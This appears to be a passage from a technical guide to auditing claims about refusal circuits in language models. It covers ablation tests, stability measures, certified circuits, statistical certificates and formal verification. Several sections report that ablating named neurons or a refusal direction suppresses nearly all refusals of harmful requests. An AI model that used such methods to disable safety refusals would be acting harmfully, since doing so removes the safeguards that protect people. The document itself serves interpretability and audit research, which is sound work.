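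Other components may also compensate for the ablated ones, which researchers call self-repair. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) lists this among the limits of ablating attention heads that affect refusal in reasoning models. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were already active before the ablation, though they often appear to switch on afterward. In their true/false task, they found components that normally oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength. When an ablation weakens the signal, these components oppose it less, so the total effect is smaller than the auditor would expect.

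They describe a component's contribution to the right answer, E, with a straight line:

E = own + γλ

λ is the dose given to the main neurons, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on them, and a negative γ marks a component that opposes them. The researchers tested 81 components in four models. γ was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, and negative in 52 of those 68. As the researchers lowered λ from 1, its value in the intact model, the contribution of one neuron in Gemma-2-9B-IT rose from −2.1 to +3.9. The relationship was linear only for λ between 1 and −1, and nobody has yet shown that refusal works the same way. An auditor who suspects compensation can measure what other components contribute before and after the ablation.

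Developers may build in redundancy on purpose. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to refuse while its known refusal directions are disabled, so that it has to learn another way to refuse. If the training works, ablating any one mechanism should leave most refusals in place, so the model would do badly on a test of necessity even though it works as its developer intended.

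### Recording the outcome

A single "pass" or "fail" would hide these differences, so the auditor should record what happened in each test and the narrowest claim it supports.

| Result | What to record |
|---|---|
| Refusals fall with the named neurons but not with controls, and general ability holds | The circuit is necessary and specific for these prompts and this scorer |
| Refusals fall with both the named neurons and the controls | The difference between the two, with the results for each control set |
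| Stock apologies disappear, but the model still declines | Support for a claim about the refusal template only |
| Refusals and general ability fall together | Inconclusive; repeat at a lower dose |
| The effect appears only on discovery prompts | The prediction failed on held-out prompts |
| Ablation does little, but patching produces refusals and its controls don't | Sufficient but not shown to be necessary; look for backups or compensation |
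| Neither ablation nor patching works, though the same software works on another behaviour | The specification is not supported on this checkpoint |

The record should also include every reply and the raw counts behind each percentage. Herring and colleagues say they used 100 test prompts, but the decimals in their second set of refusal rates are consistent with 99. Yu and colleagues say they tested the circuit alone on 50 prompts, but no count out of 50 gives the 15.63% they report for Mistral. Neither discrepancy changes the overall result, but a reader with the counts and replies could find out what happened to the missing prompt or rescore the replies under a different definition of refusal.

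## Testing whether the circuit is stable

A stability test repeats the search that produced the publisher's list of components, with one thing changed, and checks whether it finds the same components. If a new sample of prompts leads to fifty different neurons, the published fifty may reflect the original prompts more than how the model refuses. An ablation test doesn't check for this because it takes the list as given.

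### What to vary

The auditor can change the sample of prompts, the number of prompts, the words that define a refusal, the language or the discovery method.

The simplest test is a split-half comparison. The auditor divides the prompts at random into two halves, runs the search on each and compares the resulting lists. The halves must not share any prompts. Comparing a small sample with a larger one that contains it overstates agreement, because the two lists come partly from the same data. Sample size needs a separate test. If the list still changes between 100 and 200 prompts, the publisher's 16 were probably too few.

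The effect of language is harder to isolate. A model usually answers a Chinese request in Chinese, so translating the prompts also changes the opening words of a refusal, and either change could alter the list. The auditor could ask in Chinese and tell the model to reply in English, but adding that instruction also changes the prompts.

A new discovery method can pick different neurons from the original method if the two measure different properties, even when both work as intended. Disagreement between them therefore doesn't show that either list of neurons is wrong.

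### Measuring agreement

The Jaccard index, which Kasliwal and colleagues used to compare their masks, suits a published list. For two lists of length k that share s components, it is

J = s ÷ (2k − s)

The Jaccard index means little without the value expected by chance, which depends on how long the lists are. Two random lists that each contain 30% of a model's components have an index of about 0.18, but the same index would be far above chance for two lists of fifty neurons out of 350,208.

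Rank correlation compares the whole ranking. Spearman's version, written ρ, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of components and d is the difference between a component's two ranks. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Suppose one search ranks five neurons A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four neurons have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8.

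With hundreds of thousands of neurons, ρ can stay close to 1 even if the top of the ranking changes completely. Suppose a second search of Qwen3-4B swapped the top fifty neurons with the next fifty. The two published lists would share no neurons, but ρ would still be above 0.9999999999. An auditor who receives only a rank correlation should also ask for the overlap of the lists.

### Repeating the search on Qwen3-4B

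Liu and colleagues ran a split-half test on their refusal circuit. Each half produced a list of fifty neurons, and the two lists shared 47, for a Jaccard index of 47 ÷ 53, or 0.89. Two random lists drawn from all the model's neurons would share about 0.007 neurons on average (50 × 50 ÷ 350,208). Restricting both lists to layers 29 to 35, where the researchers place the circuit, would raise the expected overlap to only 0.04 neurons. The division into gatekeepers and amplifiers also reappeared.

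The agreement between the two halves of the prompts is strong evidence that the list doesn't depend on a few lucky prompts. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had said whether they split their 16 discovery prompts or the 200 from HarmBench, since agreement is harder to get between two sets of eight than between two sets of 100. They also report only one split.

Both halves used the same letter swapping, so a neuron that reacts to misspelled words could appear on both lists even if it had little to do with harm. Liu and colleagues also tried deleting the key words and using topic-matched prompts. The table shows how many neurons each pair of the three methods had in common, along with the other overlaps Liu and colleagues report.

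| What changed between the two searches | Neurons shared, out of 50 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Random half of the prompts | 47 | 0.89 |
| Compliance words, from five to two | 39 to 43 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Way of altering the prompts | 31 to 36 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Subject, from general harm to suicide | 33 | 0.49 |
| Refusal words, from one to three | 27 | 0.37 |
| A different refusal word | 15 | 0.18 |

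Only the split-half and suicide results are clearly from Qwen3-4B, because the paper doesn't name the model for the others. The paper also leaves unclear which behaviour the figures for altered prompts describe. The appendix refers to safety words, but the main text cites the appendix for sycophancy and gives a slightly different range.

The list is much less stable when the definition of refusal changes. With a different refusal word, only 30% of the neurons remained. Liu and colleagues expected this, since a new word changes the direction in their coupling formula. But a model can decline with "Sorry" or with "I can't", and if those two openings give lists that differ in 35 neurons, neither list should be called *the* refusal circuit. When the researchers searched for the neurons behind different words of the same reply, the lists shared only one to five neurons out of fifty.

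Like the ablation results, the split-half result supports the narrow claim about a refusal template. To test a broader claim, an auditor could ablate each opening word's list separately and score the full replies by the same rules. If both ablations reduced refusals of every kind, the choice of word would matter less than the 30% overlap suggests.

Liu and colleagues don't report repeating the refusal search in Chinese, which Qwen3-4B also supports. They did try other discovery methods, three of them based on gradients, but they compared the effects of ablating the neurons, not which neurons each method found. On Qwen3-4B, ablating the top fifty neurons from the three gradient methods lowered the logit gap by 37.5%, 45.1% and 51.7%, compared with 61.2% for their own method. The methods may have found mostly the same neurons, or quite different ones that also matter, and publishing the four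 lists of neurons would show which.

### A guarantee against changed prompts

A split-half test covers one division of the prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that covers any combination of changes to the prompts, up to a stated number of changes. Each change can add, remove or replace a prompt. The guarantee works with any discovery method that returns the same yes or no for each component regardless of the order of the prompts.

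The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many random subsets of the examples by deleting each example with probability p. Anani and colleagues use 1,000 subsets.
2. Run the discovery method on each subset and record which components it selects.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the subsets, and exclude it if it is missing from more than τ. Otherwise, make no decision about it and leave it out of the circuit.
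4. Calculate the number of changes, r, that the guarantee covers:

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

To derive the formula, suppose someone replaces one example. With probability p, the random deletion removes that example, and the discovery method receives the same subset as before. The replacement can therefore affect at most a share 1 − p of the votes. With r changes, the deletion removes all the changed examples with probability pʳ, so the share of votes can move by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that started above τ keeps its majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, and solving for r gives the formula.

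Anani and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and p to 0.6 in their main image tests. One change can shift a component's vote by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, which is still a majority. Two changes could shift it by 0.64, to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one change.

This example also shows that the paper's proof does not fully support its theorem. The theorem states that a certified component stays certified after the changes, but the proof shows only that it keeps a majority. A vote of 0.55 is a majority but well short of the 0.95 needed for certification, so an auditor who repeated the procedure on the changed examples might get no decision for that component. The true vote shares are also unknown, so the researchers estimate them from the subsets, with a correction for testing many components at once, and claim 99.9% confidence.

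The main results are for image recognition. The researchers looked for a circuit for each of 100 categories, such as African crocodile or digital watch, using 50 images per category. The certified crocodile circuit kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds, and the certified watch circuit dropped neurons that respond to hands and wrists. A similar approach could help with refusal, where a neuron may react to a subject that happens to be common among the harmful prompts.

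With everything outside the certified circuit switched off, a ResNet-101 image model classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits twice as large. But the test for each category used only images from that category, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles. This may be why certified circuits scored 94% on a set of difficult photographs on which the intact model scored 7%.

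Anani and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small on three simple language tasks, such as working out which of two people received a gift. Here the guarantee covered 8 to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. The larger numbers come from deleting each prompt with probability 0.99, which leaves one prompt on average and none in about 37% of the subsets. The paper doesn't explain what the discovery method does with an empty set, so the guarantee of 59 changes deserves some caution.

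None of the tests involved refusal, but applying the procedure to Qwen3-4B would take little compute. Liu and colleagues' method computes a score for each prompt before combining the scores, so an auditor could store them and recombine them for every subset without running the model again. In the image tests, storing scores this way meant that 1,000 subsets took about 2.4 times as much compute as a single search. With 16 prompts and the settings from the image tests, each subset would contain about six prompts and the guarantee would cover one change. With 200 prompts, the auditor could delete 90% for each subset, leaving about 20, and the guarantee would cover five changes.

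The guarantee would not cover a new refusal word, another language or a different discovery method. It also can't show that the neurons matter, because a mistake that the discovery method makes on every subset will still be certified.

### A stable ranking that fails

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stable ranking can fail badly. Seth and co-author Sankarapu also worked on the weight edit and the pilot for outside checks described earlier.

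They ablate weight rows, setting every number in a row to zero. A row produces one number in the output of a weight matrix, and the rows can come from any matrix in the attention or feed-forward part of a layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 of them. The study compares seven selectors, which are methods for ranking rows by importance:

- Random gives each row a random score.
- Magnitude uses the average size of the weights in the row.
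- Wanda also takes into account how large the row's inputs usually are.
- MeanActivation uses the average size of the row's output.
- LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) starts from the model's output and divides the credit for it backwards, layer by layer.
- IG (integrated gradients) adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.
- Consensus-2 averages the rankings from LRP and IG.

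The researchers first tested whether each selector could identify rows that a model doesn't need. They zeroed the 30% of rows that the selector ranked lowest and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. If the selector is good, perplexity should stay low. They also zeroed the highest-ranked 30%, which should raise perplexity much more. To measure stability, they compared each selector's rankings based on 8 samples of ordinary text with its rankings based on 128.

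These are the results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact.

| Selector | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 samples | Jaccard index, lowest 30% | Perplexity without the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| MeanActivation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| Consensus-2 | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |

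MeanActivation produced almost the same ranking from 8 samples as from 128, but removing the rows it rated least important left the model unusable. Wanda's ranking was even more stable, and removing its lowest-ranked rows damaged the model even more. Magnitude doesn't use any text, so its ranking can't change with the sample, yet removing rows by that ranking gave a perplexity of about a million, worse than Random.

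Some rows have large outputs whatever the input text, so a ranking by size hardly depends on the text. The selectors based on credit or gradients depend more on the sample, which makes them less stable and, in this test, far more accurate. When the researchers switched from Wikipedia text to a general web collection, LRP's lowest 30% had a Jaccard index of only 0.65 with its earlier choice, but perplexity stayed in the same range (732, compared with 830 before).

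The 8 samples were among the 128, which inflates all the stability figures. A perplexity of 66 is also poor compared with 10.6, so no selector found 30% of the model that could be removed without much harm. The pattern didn't hold in Gemma-3-12B. Removing the lowest 10% chosen by MeanActivation or Wanda left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing IG's lowest 10% raised it to 57.1. At 30%, MeanActivation and Wanda failed in this model too.

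A publisher could report a rank correlation of 0.994 for a list of refusal neurons, and an auditor could reproduce it exactly, even if the list were wrong. Stability is therefore worth measuring only alongside an ablation test.

### Making a model refuse more

Eswar and colleagues then used the same intervention on refusal, in the chat versions of three Llama models and Qwen3-8B. They looked for rows that push the model towards compliance more strongly on harmful prompts than on matching harmless ones, avoided rows that matter for general language, and zeroed the highest-ranked rows. If a selector works, the model should refuse more harmful requests. They tried five of the seven selectors, leaving out Magnitude and Wanda, and used prompts about hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law.

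In Llama-3.1-8B, the intact model's refusal rate on harmful prompts ranged from 2.4% for legal prompts to 48.8% for hate prompts. With rows chosen by LRP, IG or Consensus-2, the model refused 82 to 95% of the hate and crime prompts and at most 8% of the matching harmless ones. With rows chosen by MeanActivation, refusals of hate prompts instead fell from 48.8% to 12.4%. MeanActivation therefore failed this test as well, despite its rank correlation of 0.994.

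The researchers ran layer-matched controls for LRP on this model, using three random sets of rows.

| Harm category | Refusals with LRP's rows zeroed | Refusals with random rows zeroed, average |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The controls are good evidence that the particular rows matter, and not just their layers. But comparing against them overstates the gain. On hate prompts, zeroing random rows reduced refusals below the intact model's 48.8%, so LRP's advantage is 54 points over the controls but only about 33 over the model as released. An auditor should report both comparisons. The researchers ran these controls for one selector on one model, so the results don't show that the choice of rows matters equally for IG or in Qwen3-8B.

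The headline refusal rates are also somewhat inflated. For each combination of model, selector and category, the researchers tried at least 36 settings and reported the one with the most refusals, subject to limits on perplexity and on refusals of harmless requests. Refusal rates at nearby settings were roughly 10 to 20 points lower.

The edits that increased refusals also made the models less useful. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, over-refusal rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The rate was only 8% on the matching harmless prompts, which suggests that the edit made the model more likely to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 22 to 34 points after the hate and crime edits. The medical and legal edits did more damage because they removed up to about 10% of the rows. The model refused 77% of harmful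 medical prompts after the medical edit, but both edits left it unable to do much else, with GSM8K accuracy at about zero and the MMLU knowledge score down by about 45 points.

The over-refusal also makes another result harder to interpret. After the hate and crime edits, the models refused 76 to 98% of requests on SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 kinds of harmful request. Eswar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned more than refusal-like openings. They had good reason to check, because both their selection method and their scorer respond to how a refusal starts. However, a model that refuses most alarming-sounding requests would score well on SORRY-Bench even if it couldn't tell which ones were harmful.

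### Two lists that both work

LRP and IG could both make the models refuse more, but they chose very different rows. The Jaccard index for their top 1% of rows was between 0.03 and 0.06 in every model and harm category, compared with 0.005 for random lists. The paper restates this as 3 to 6 shared rows out of every 100, which understates the overlap. The index divides the number of shared rows by the number of distinct rows across both lists, so about 6 to 11% of each list is shared.

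Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows are each enough to produce it. If so, an auditor who runs a different discovery method on Qwen3-4B and finds fifty other neurons hasn't shown that the published list is wrong, because both lists may be valid. The auditor should ablate both lists, separately and together, before deciding what the disagreement means.

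The low overlap has two other possible explanations. The shared rows might cause most of the effect on refusal while the rest contribute little, which an auditor could test by zeroing only the rows that one selector chose and the other didn't. The lists may also be more alike than they seem. Of LRP's top rows in Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% belong to the gate and up matrices. If LRP picked a neuron's gate row and IG picked its up row, the lists would share no row, but zeroing either row would silence the same neuron. Converting rows to neurons before measuring overlap would remove this problem.

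The lists also depended on the kind of harm. In Qwen3-8B, LRP's rows for hate and crime prompts had a Jaccard index of 0.445, and its rows for medical and legal prompts had an index of 0.287. Between these two groups, the index was never above 0.13. A publisher who searched only with crime prompts might therefore find a list that is of little use for checking refusals of medical requests.

The study didn't test necessity, as its authors state, which limits what it can show about a published refusal circuit. Zeroing rows that favour compliance shows that a model can be made to refuse more, and in more than one way. It doesn't identify the components that produced refusals in the intact model. Those components might be few and irreplaceable even if there are hundreds of ways to add refusals. Liu and colleagues' claim about fifty neurons concerns the intact model, so the redundancy found in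 this study is a reason to look for alternatives to their list, but not evidence that any exist.

### One refusal direction or several

Redundancy is relevant to the question of how many directions in the residual stream control refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported a single direction in 2024, but *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) found several that work independently. Eswar and colleagues side with the later paper, arguing that a mechanism with several directions would naturally allow many separate sets of rows to produce refusal.

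Low overlap between two lists of a circuit's components doesn't reveal how many refusal directions the model has. Several directions would produce low overlap, but a single direction could too, because many heads and neurons can write along it. For example, if 100 neurons each added one unit to a single refusal direction, two lists of 50 could have no neuron in common and each account for half of the signal.

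An auditor with two working lists could investigate this directly by measuring how ablating each list changes the residual stream and comparing the two changes. If the changes lie along the same direction, both lists probably affect the same signal. If they are at right angles and both reduce refusals, there is probably more than one signal. The answer could differ between models, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* suggests it could also differ between categories of refusal.

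Whether the model has one refusal direction or several also affects what a publisher can claim. If it has only one, a specification of that direction covers every neuron that writes to it, including neurons nobody has identified yet. If it has several, a specification of one direction may pass every test on the prompts it was made for and still omit the mechanism behind other refusals.

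## Deciding how many trials are enough

An auditor can test only a sample of prompts, so chance affects every result. When Liu and colleagues patched their fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B, the model refused all six harmless prompts tested. If patching worked on only 60% of such prompts, six successes in a row would still happen 4.7% of the time. At the usual 5% standard, the result therefore supports the claim that the true rate is above 60%, but not a much stronger claim.

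He and colleagues worked out how many trials are enough to check a claim about a model's internals, and which claims no number of trials can check.

### What a certificate guarantees

The auditor first writes down a claim with a threshold, τ, such as "ablating the named components stops the refusal on more than 90% of harmful prompts". The auditor also sets an error level, α, the largest acceptable chance of asserting the claim if it is false. Each trial draws a new prompt at random, makes the intervention and records a success or a failure. A certificate is a rule that determines, after each trial, whether the auditor may stop and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the chance that the rule allows this is at most α, however long the test runs.

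An auditor who runs an ordinary significance test after every ten prompts and stops at the first good result has many chances to pass by luck. A certificate prevents this with a running score that starts at 1, rises with each success and falls with each failure. The amounts are set so that the score doesn't grow on average if the true success rate is at or below the threshold. The score is then like the money of a gambler who brings $1 to a game that is fair or worse and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding $20. An auditor who waits for the score to reach 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of asserting a false claim, however often they check.

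The certificates for circuits need a yes-or-no outcome from each trial, but many of Liu and colleagues' results are average reductions in the logit gap. A publisher could convert such a result into yes-or-no outcomes by predicting, for example, that ablation will lower the gap by at least 30% on more than 90% of new prompts.

### The fewest trials that could work

The number of trials depends on how easily the auditor could confuse the real mechanism with one that makes the claim false. He and colleagues measure this with the information distance, D*. Of all the mechanisms that would make the claim false, consider the one that is hardest to tell apart from the real one. D* is the average amount of evidence that a trial provides against this closest rival, if the auditor divides the trials among the possible interventions in the best way. Any certificate that is sure to confirm a true claim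 eventually must satisfy

expected number of trials ≥ log(1/α) ÷ D*

where log is the natural logarithm.

If the claim concerns one named circuit with a true success rate of p, the closest rival is a circuit that succeeds exactly at the threshold, and

D* = p log(p/τ) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.90, α is 0.05 and the true rate is 0.98. A success is then 1.089 times as likely at the true rate as at the threshold (0.98 ÷ 0.90), and a failure is 0.2 times as likely (0.02 ÷ 0.10). Averaging the logs of these ratios, weighted by the true rates of success and failure, gives D* = 0.98 × 0.0852 − 0.02 × 1.609 = 0.0513. Since log(1/α) = log(20) = 2.996, the auditor needs an average of at least 2.996 ÷ 0.0513, or about 58, trials.

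If the true rate is 0.92, each success is only 1.022 times as likely as it would be at the threshold, so D* drops to 0.00237 and the bound rises to about 1,265 trials. For small gaps between the true rate and the threshold, D* is roughly the square of the gap divided by 2τ(1 − τ), so halving the gap roughly quadruples the bound. At a true rate of exactly 0.90, the claim is false and D* is zero.

A test with a fixed number of prompts can be shorter if the auditor accepts that it may fail to confirm a true claim. For example, 29 successes in a row are enough to support a rate above 90% at the 5% level. But a circuit with a true rate of 98% would fail at least once in 29 trials 44% of the time, and starting again would raise the auditor's chance of confirming a false claim.

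### Why real tests take longer

The bound describes an ideal auditor who knows the true rate and can choose how much the score rises or falls to suit it. A real auditor doesn't know the rate, so the score has to allow for many possible rates. If there are several candidate circuits, the auditor also uses some trials on poor ones.

He and colleagues simulated audits of a small recurrent network, a type of model that reads its input one step at a time. The audits tested the claim that some set of at most three hidden units carried the answer to a simple task, with a threshold of 0.90. There were 42 candidate sets.

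| True success rate of the best set | Lower bound on average trials | Median trials in 1,000 simulated audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 293 | 1,280 |
| 0.92 | about 1,265 | 5,810 |
| 0.91 | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 0.905 | 21,200 | 83,700 |

The audits in the table took four to five times as many trials as the bound. Across all the simulated audits, including those of six language models, the factor ranged from 3.5 to 19.

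Some of the extra trials are needed because there are 42 candidates. The researchers' "witness certificate" keeps a score for each candidate and averages them. If 41 of the scores fall to almost nothing, the remaining one has to reach 20 × 42, or 840, to bring the average to 20. This only about doubles the number of trials, because that number grows with the logarithm of the required score, and log(840) is 6.7 while log(20) is 3.0. An alternative certificate multiplies the scores, so the poor candidates' low scores pull down the product even when the good candidate's score is high. In the language models it took 5 to 143 times as many trials.

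The auditor of a published specification has only one candidate to test. The publisher may have tried thousands before choosing it, but this doesn't affect the guarantee as long as the auditor uses held-out prompts. This has been proved for any search method, including one that makes mistakes.

Researchers usually run a circuit on a batch of prompts and compare its success rate directly with the threshold. When He and colleagues did this with 100 prompts, they wrongly asserted claims that were off by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16% of the time. These errors are common because a circuit with a true rate of 89.5% will score above 90% on about 39% of random batches of 100. The certificate never led to a false assertion in 3,600 audits of equally false claims about the language models.

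An auditor can estimate how many trials a claim will need before starting. In one study, researchers ran pilot tests on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, then recorded each claim about attention heads with a predicted number of trials. They then audited 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of trials fell within the predicted range, which the researchers had expected to hold 80% of the time. They registered only claims that the pilot tests had supported, so the high success rate does not mean that most circuit claims are true. The results do suggest that publishers would help auditors plan the number of trials by reporting a pilot success rate.

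### "Some circuit is enough" and "no smaller circuit is"

A claim that some set of at most three heads is enough to carry an answer is existential, so the auditor can prove it by finding one set that works. To prove the universal claim that no set of one or two heads is enough, the auditor has to rule out every such set. The lower bound for a universal claim is the sum of the bounds for all the sets.

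Most small sets take few trials to rule out. With a threshold of 90%, rejecting a set that succeeds half the time takes at least six trials on average, while rejecting one that succeeds 88% of the time takes at least 1,425, about 240 times as many. The total number of trials therefore depends on how many sets there are and how many of them fall just short of the threshold.

The difference was large for Qwen2.5-3B, one of the models that He and colleagues tested on capital cities. Certifying that a set of three attention heads was enough took 100 trials. Ruling out each of the model's 576 heads on its own took 1,152 trials, and ruling out every pair took 331,456, so the smallest sufficient set at this threshold has exactly three heads. The researchers found the exact minimum size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task.

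An auditor can feasibly test a publisher's claim that fifty neurons are enough to produce a refusal. Testing every possible counterexample to the claim that no 49 neurons in Qwen3-4B are enough would be impossible, because there are about 10²⁰⁹ sets of that size. The auditor could still test the weaker claim that none of the fifty can be left out, which requires checking only the fifty lists that each omit one neuron.

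### Equal behaviour, different circuits

Like the capital-city models, other models can behave alike but differ in circuit size. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to classify sequences by whether they had an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.90, the smallest sufficient set had two hidden units in 10 networks, three in 19 networks and four in one network.

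They found a similar difference in six versions of GPT-2 small. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. OpenAI's original needed three attention heads at the same threshold, while each of the five models trained by a Stanford group needed two. Those five differed only in their random seed, but the pair of heads was different in each.

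The number of trials needed to certify these sizes varied even more. The best three heads in OpenAI's model succeeded 90.5% of the time, just above the threshold, and certification took a median of 93,916 trials. The best pair in one of the Stanford models succeeded 97.5% of the time, and certification took 391. Raising the threshold to 0.95 changed the size from three heads to four in OpenAI's model and from two to three in two of the others. A circuit size is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and a difference of less than a percentage point in success rate may determine whether the reported size is two heads or three.

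The size can also change during training. At a threshold of 0.95, it rose from two heads to three and fell back to two in the second half of one Stanford model's training, while the model's accuracy stayed above 97%. None of these tasks involved refusal, but the results are another reason to repeat the test on each new checkpoint.

### Certifying a refusal direction

He and colleagues also applied their method to the refusal direction reported in 2024. In the five of their seven models that refused most harmful requests, they used the 2024 method to compute candidate directions at every layer and at each of the last five prompt tokens. The claim was that removing at least one of these directions would stop the model from refusing on more than 90% of harmful requests.

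The researchers certified in all five models that removing a direction suppresses refusal, using 120 to 200 queries per model. The intact models refused 65 to 91% of harmful requests. With the certified direction removed, they refused at most 1.4% of 572 requests. The researchers also certified that adding a direction causes refusal, and doing so made the models refuse 94.5 to 99.8% of harmless requests.

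So few queries were enough because the effect was far above the threshold. If 98.6% of replies are not refusals, the lower bound is 48 trials, compared with 1,265 at 92%. An auditor can expect to test a claim about a strong effect with few queries, and should be suspicious of a publisher who sets the threshold just below the result.

He and colleagues conclude that refusal in these models depends on one direction. The certificates support this in that removing one direction is enough to stop nearly all refusals. They don't rule out other directions whose removal would have the same effect, because that would require a universal claim. The registered claim also includes no controls, so an auditor could register a second claim that removing a random direction leaves most refusals in place.

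The scoring is a bigger limitation. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, and stored only that yes-or-no result. The certificate limits the chance that an unrepresentative sample of prompts led to a false conclusion, but it doesn't limit scoring errors. Suppose 98.6% of replies are scored as non-refusals, but a fifth of those decline in other words. The true rate of non-refusal would then be 79%, well below the threshold. More queries would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer, and nobody could rescore the replies because they weren't stored.

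An auditor can allow for some scoring error by raising the threshold. If hand labelling shows that the scorer misses refusals in at most 5% of all replies, the auditor can claim a true non-refusal rate above 90% by certifying a scored rate above 95%. With 98.6% of replies scored as non-refusals, this would raise the lower bound on the number of trials from 48 to 159. The 5% figure is an estimate from a sample, so it also needs a margin of error.

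The guarantee also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. He and colleagues used the instruction sets released with the 2024 study, so their result doesn't cover requests in another language or prompts written to get round a refusal.

### Checking every input in a set

Another approach is to list the inputs and prove that the claim holds for all of them. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this for a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The circuit chooses whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. It has three edges, or connections, from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward block, from that block to one attention head, and from that head to the scores for the two marks.

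The proof covers 1,280 prompts, half for each type of quotation mark. Somani translated the circuit into exact arithmetic and used a solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample. It confirmed four properties:

- The circuit chooses the correct mark on every prompt.
- Irrelevant changes to the content, within the listed set, do not affect the choice.
- Deleting any one of the three edges changes the choice on 640 of the prompts.
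- Changing every number in the final residual stream by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

Anyone could check the first three by running the circuit on all the prompts. The fourth covers infinitely many possible changes, so no sample could establish it. For each prompt, Somani calculated how large a change the choice could withstand:

radius = lead of the chosen mark ÷ Σ|uᵢ − vᵢ|

Here u and v are the vectors the model uses to score the chosen mark and the other one. A lead of 3 and a sum of 200 would give a radius of 0.015. The smallest radius across the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515, and the whole verification took 67 seconds.

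The proof has no error level because it involved no sampling, but it applies only to the listed prompts. Somani reports that an earlier circuit with 17 edges, which he selected using 768 prompts, gave the wrong mark on one of 512 new prompts. A score of 511 out of 512 supports a success rate above 99%, but the one failure disproves a claim that the circuit is always right.

Somani also had to change the model substantially to make the proof possible. He started from a model with a simpler activation function and attention rule than GPT-2's, and removed its normalisation steps. He then replaced the way the attention head selects tokens with a short symbolic program and retrained the weights that carry the program's output. He says the proof applies to this rebuilt model, not the original.

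Even the rebuilt model can get the right answer without the circuit. When Somani disabled the head in the verified circuit and a second head that he had also replaced, the full model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. His proof that each edge is necessary applies only to the circuit running alone, so an auditor can't use it to conclude that the full model needs those edges.

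Nobody has published a proof of this kind for refusal, and one would be harder to produce because no rule identifies a harmful request as simply as a rule gives the correct quotation mark. The quotation mark proof also covers a choice between two tokens, whereas a refusal is a whole reply.

### What researchers have proved about formal limits

The main formal result in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) is a method for calculating a guaranteed upper limit on the error of an interpretable replacement network. This network is the second model that supplies the learned features in some circuit specifications.

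The method starts with a box of residual-stream values around those for a given sentence, intended to cover rewordings of it. It then bounds how much the replacement's output can differ from the original layer's output at any point in the box. If no number in the output can differ by more than δ, the replacement is "δ-equivalent" to the layer on that box.

Suppose a layer computes 2x, its replacement computes 1.5x + 1, and x can be anything from 1 to 3. The difference is 0.5x − 1, which is between −0.5 and 0.5, so δ is 0.5. A cruder method would calculate the two ranges separately, as 2 to 6 and 2.5 to 5.5, and conclude only that the difference is at most 3.5. Both limits are sound, meaning the real error can't exceed them, but only the first is tight. Ladner and Althoff prove that their method is always sound. It isn't always tight, because exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard,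 as earlier research showed, and the time it takes can grow impractically fast with the size of the network.

Their measurements are less encouraging than the proof. In GPT-2, the limits grew in later layers, but so did the errors they found by searching for bad cases, so loose calculations can't fully explain the growth. Retraining one replacement with verification in mind lowered its limit by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

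In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features for a request about how to "culture a sample" concerned biology, and all four disappeared after a small change to the model's activations. The changed activations came from a search among blends of the activations for different rewordings, so they may not correspond to any sentence a user could type. The example shows that the features are fragile, but not that swapping a synonym would fool an auditor.

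These results apply to refusal specifications written in terms of learned features, not to those that name neurons or a direction in the model itself. Each guarantee also covers only one layer. Combining them into a guarantee for the whole model would require each layer's box to contain everything the previous layer can produce, and Ladner and Althoff's boxes are still too small. Even a replacement that closely matches its layer could lack a feature for something unsafe.

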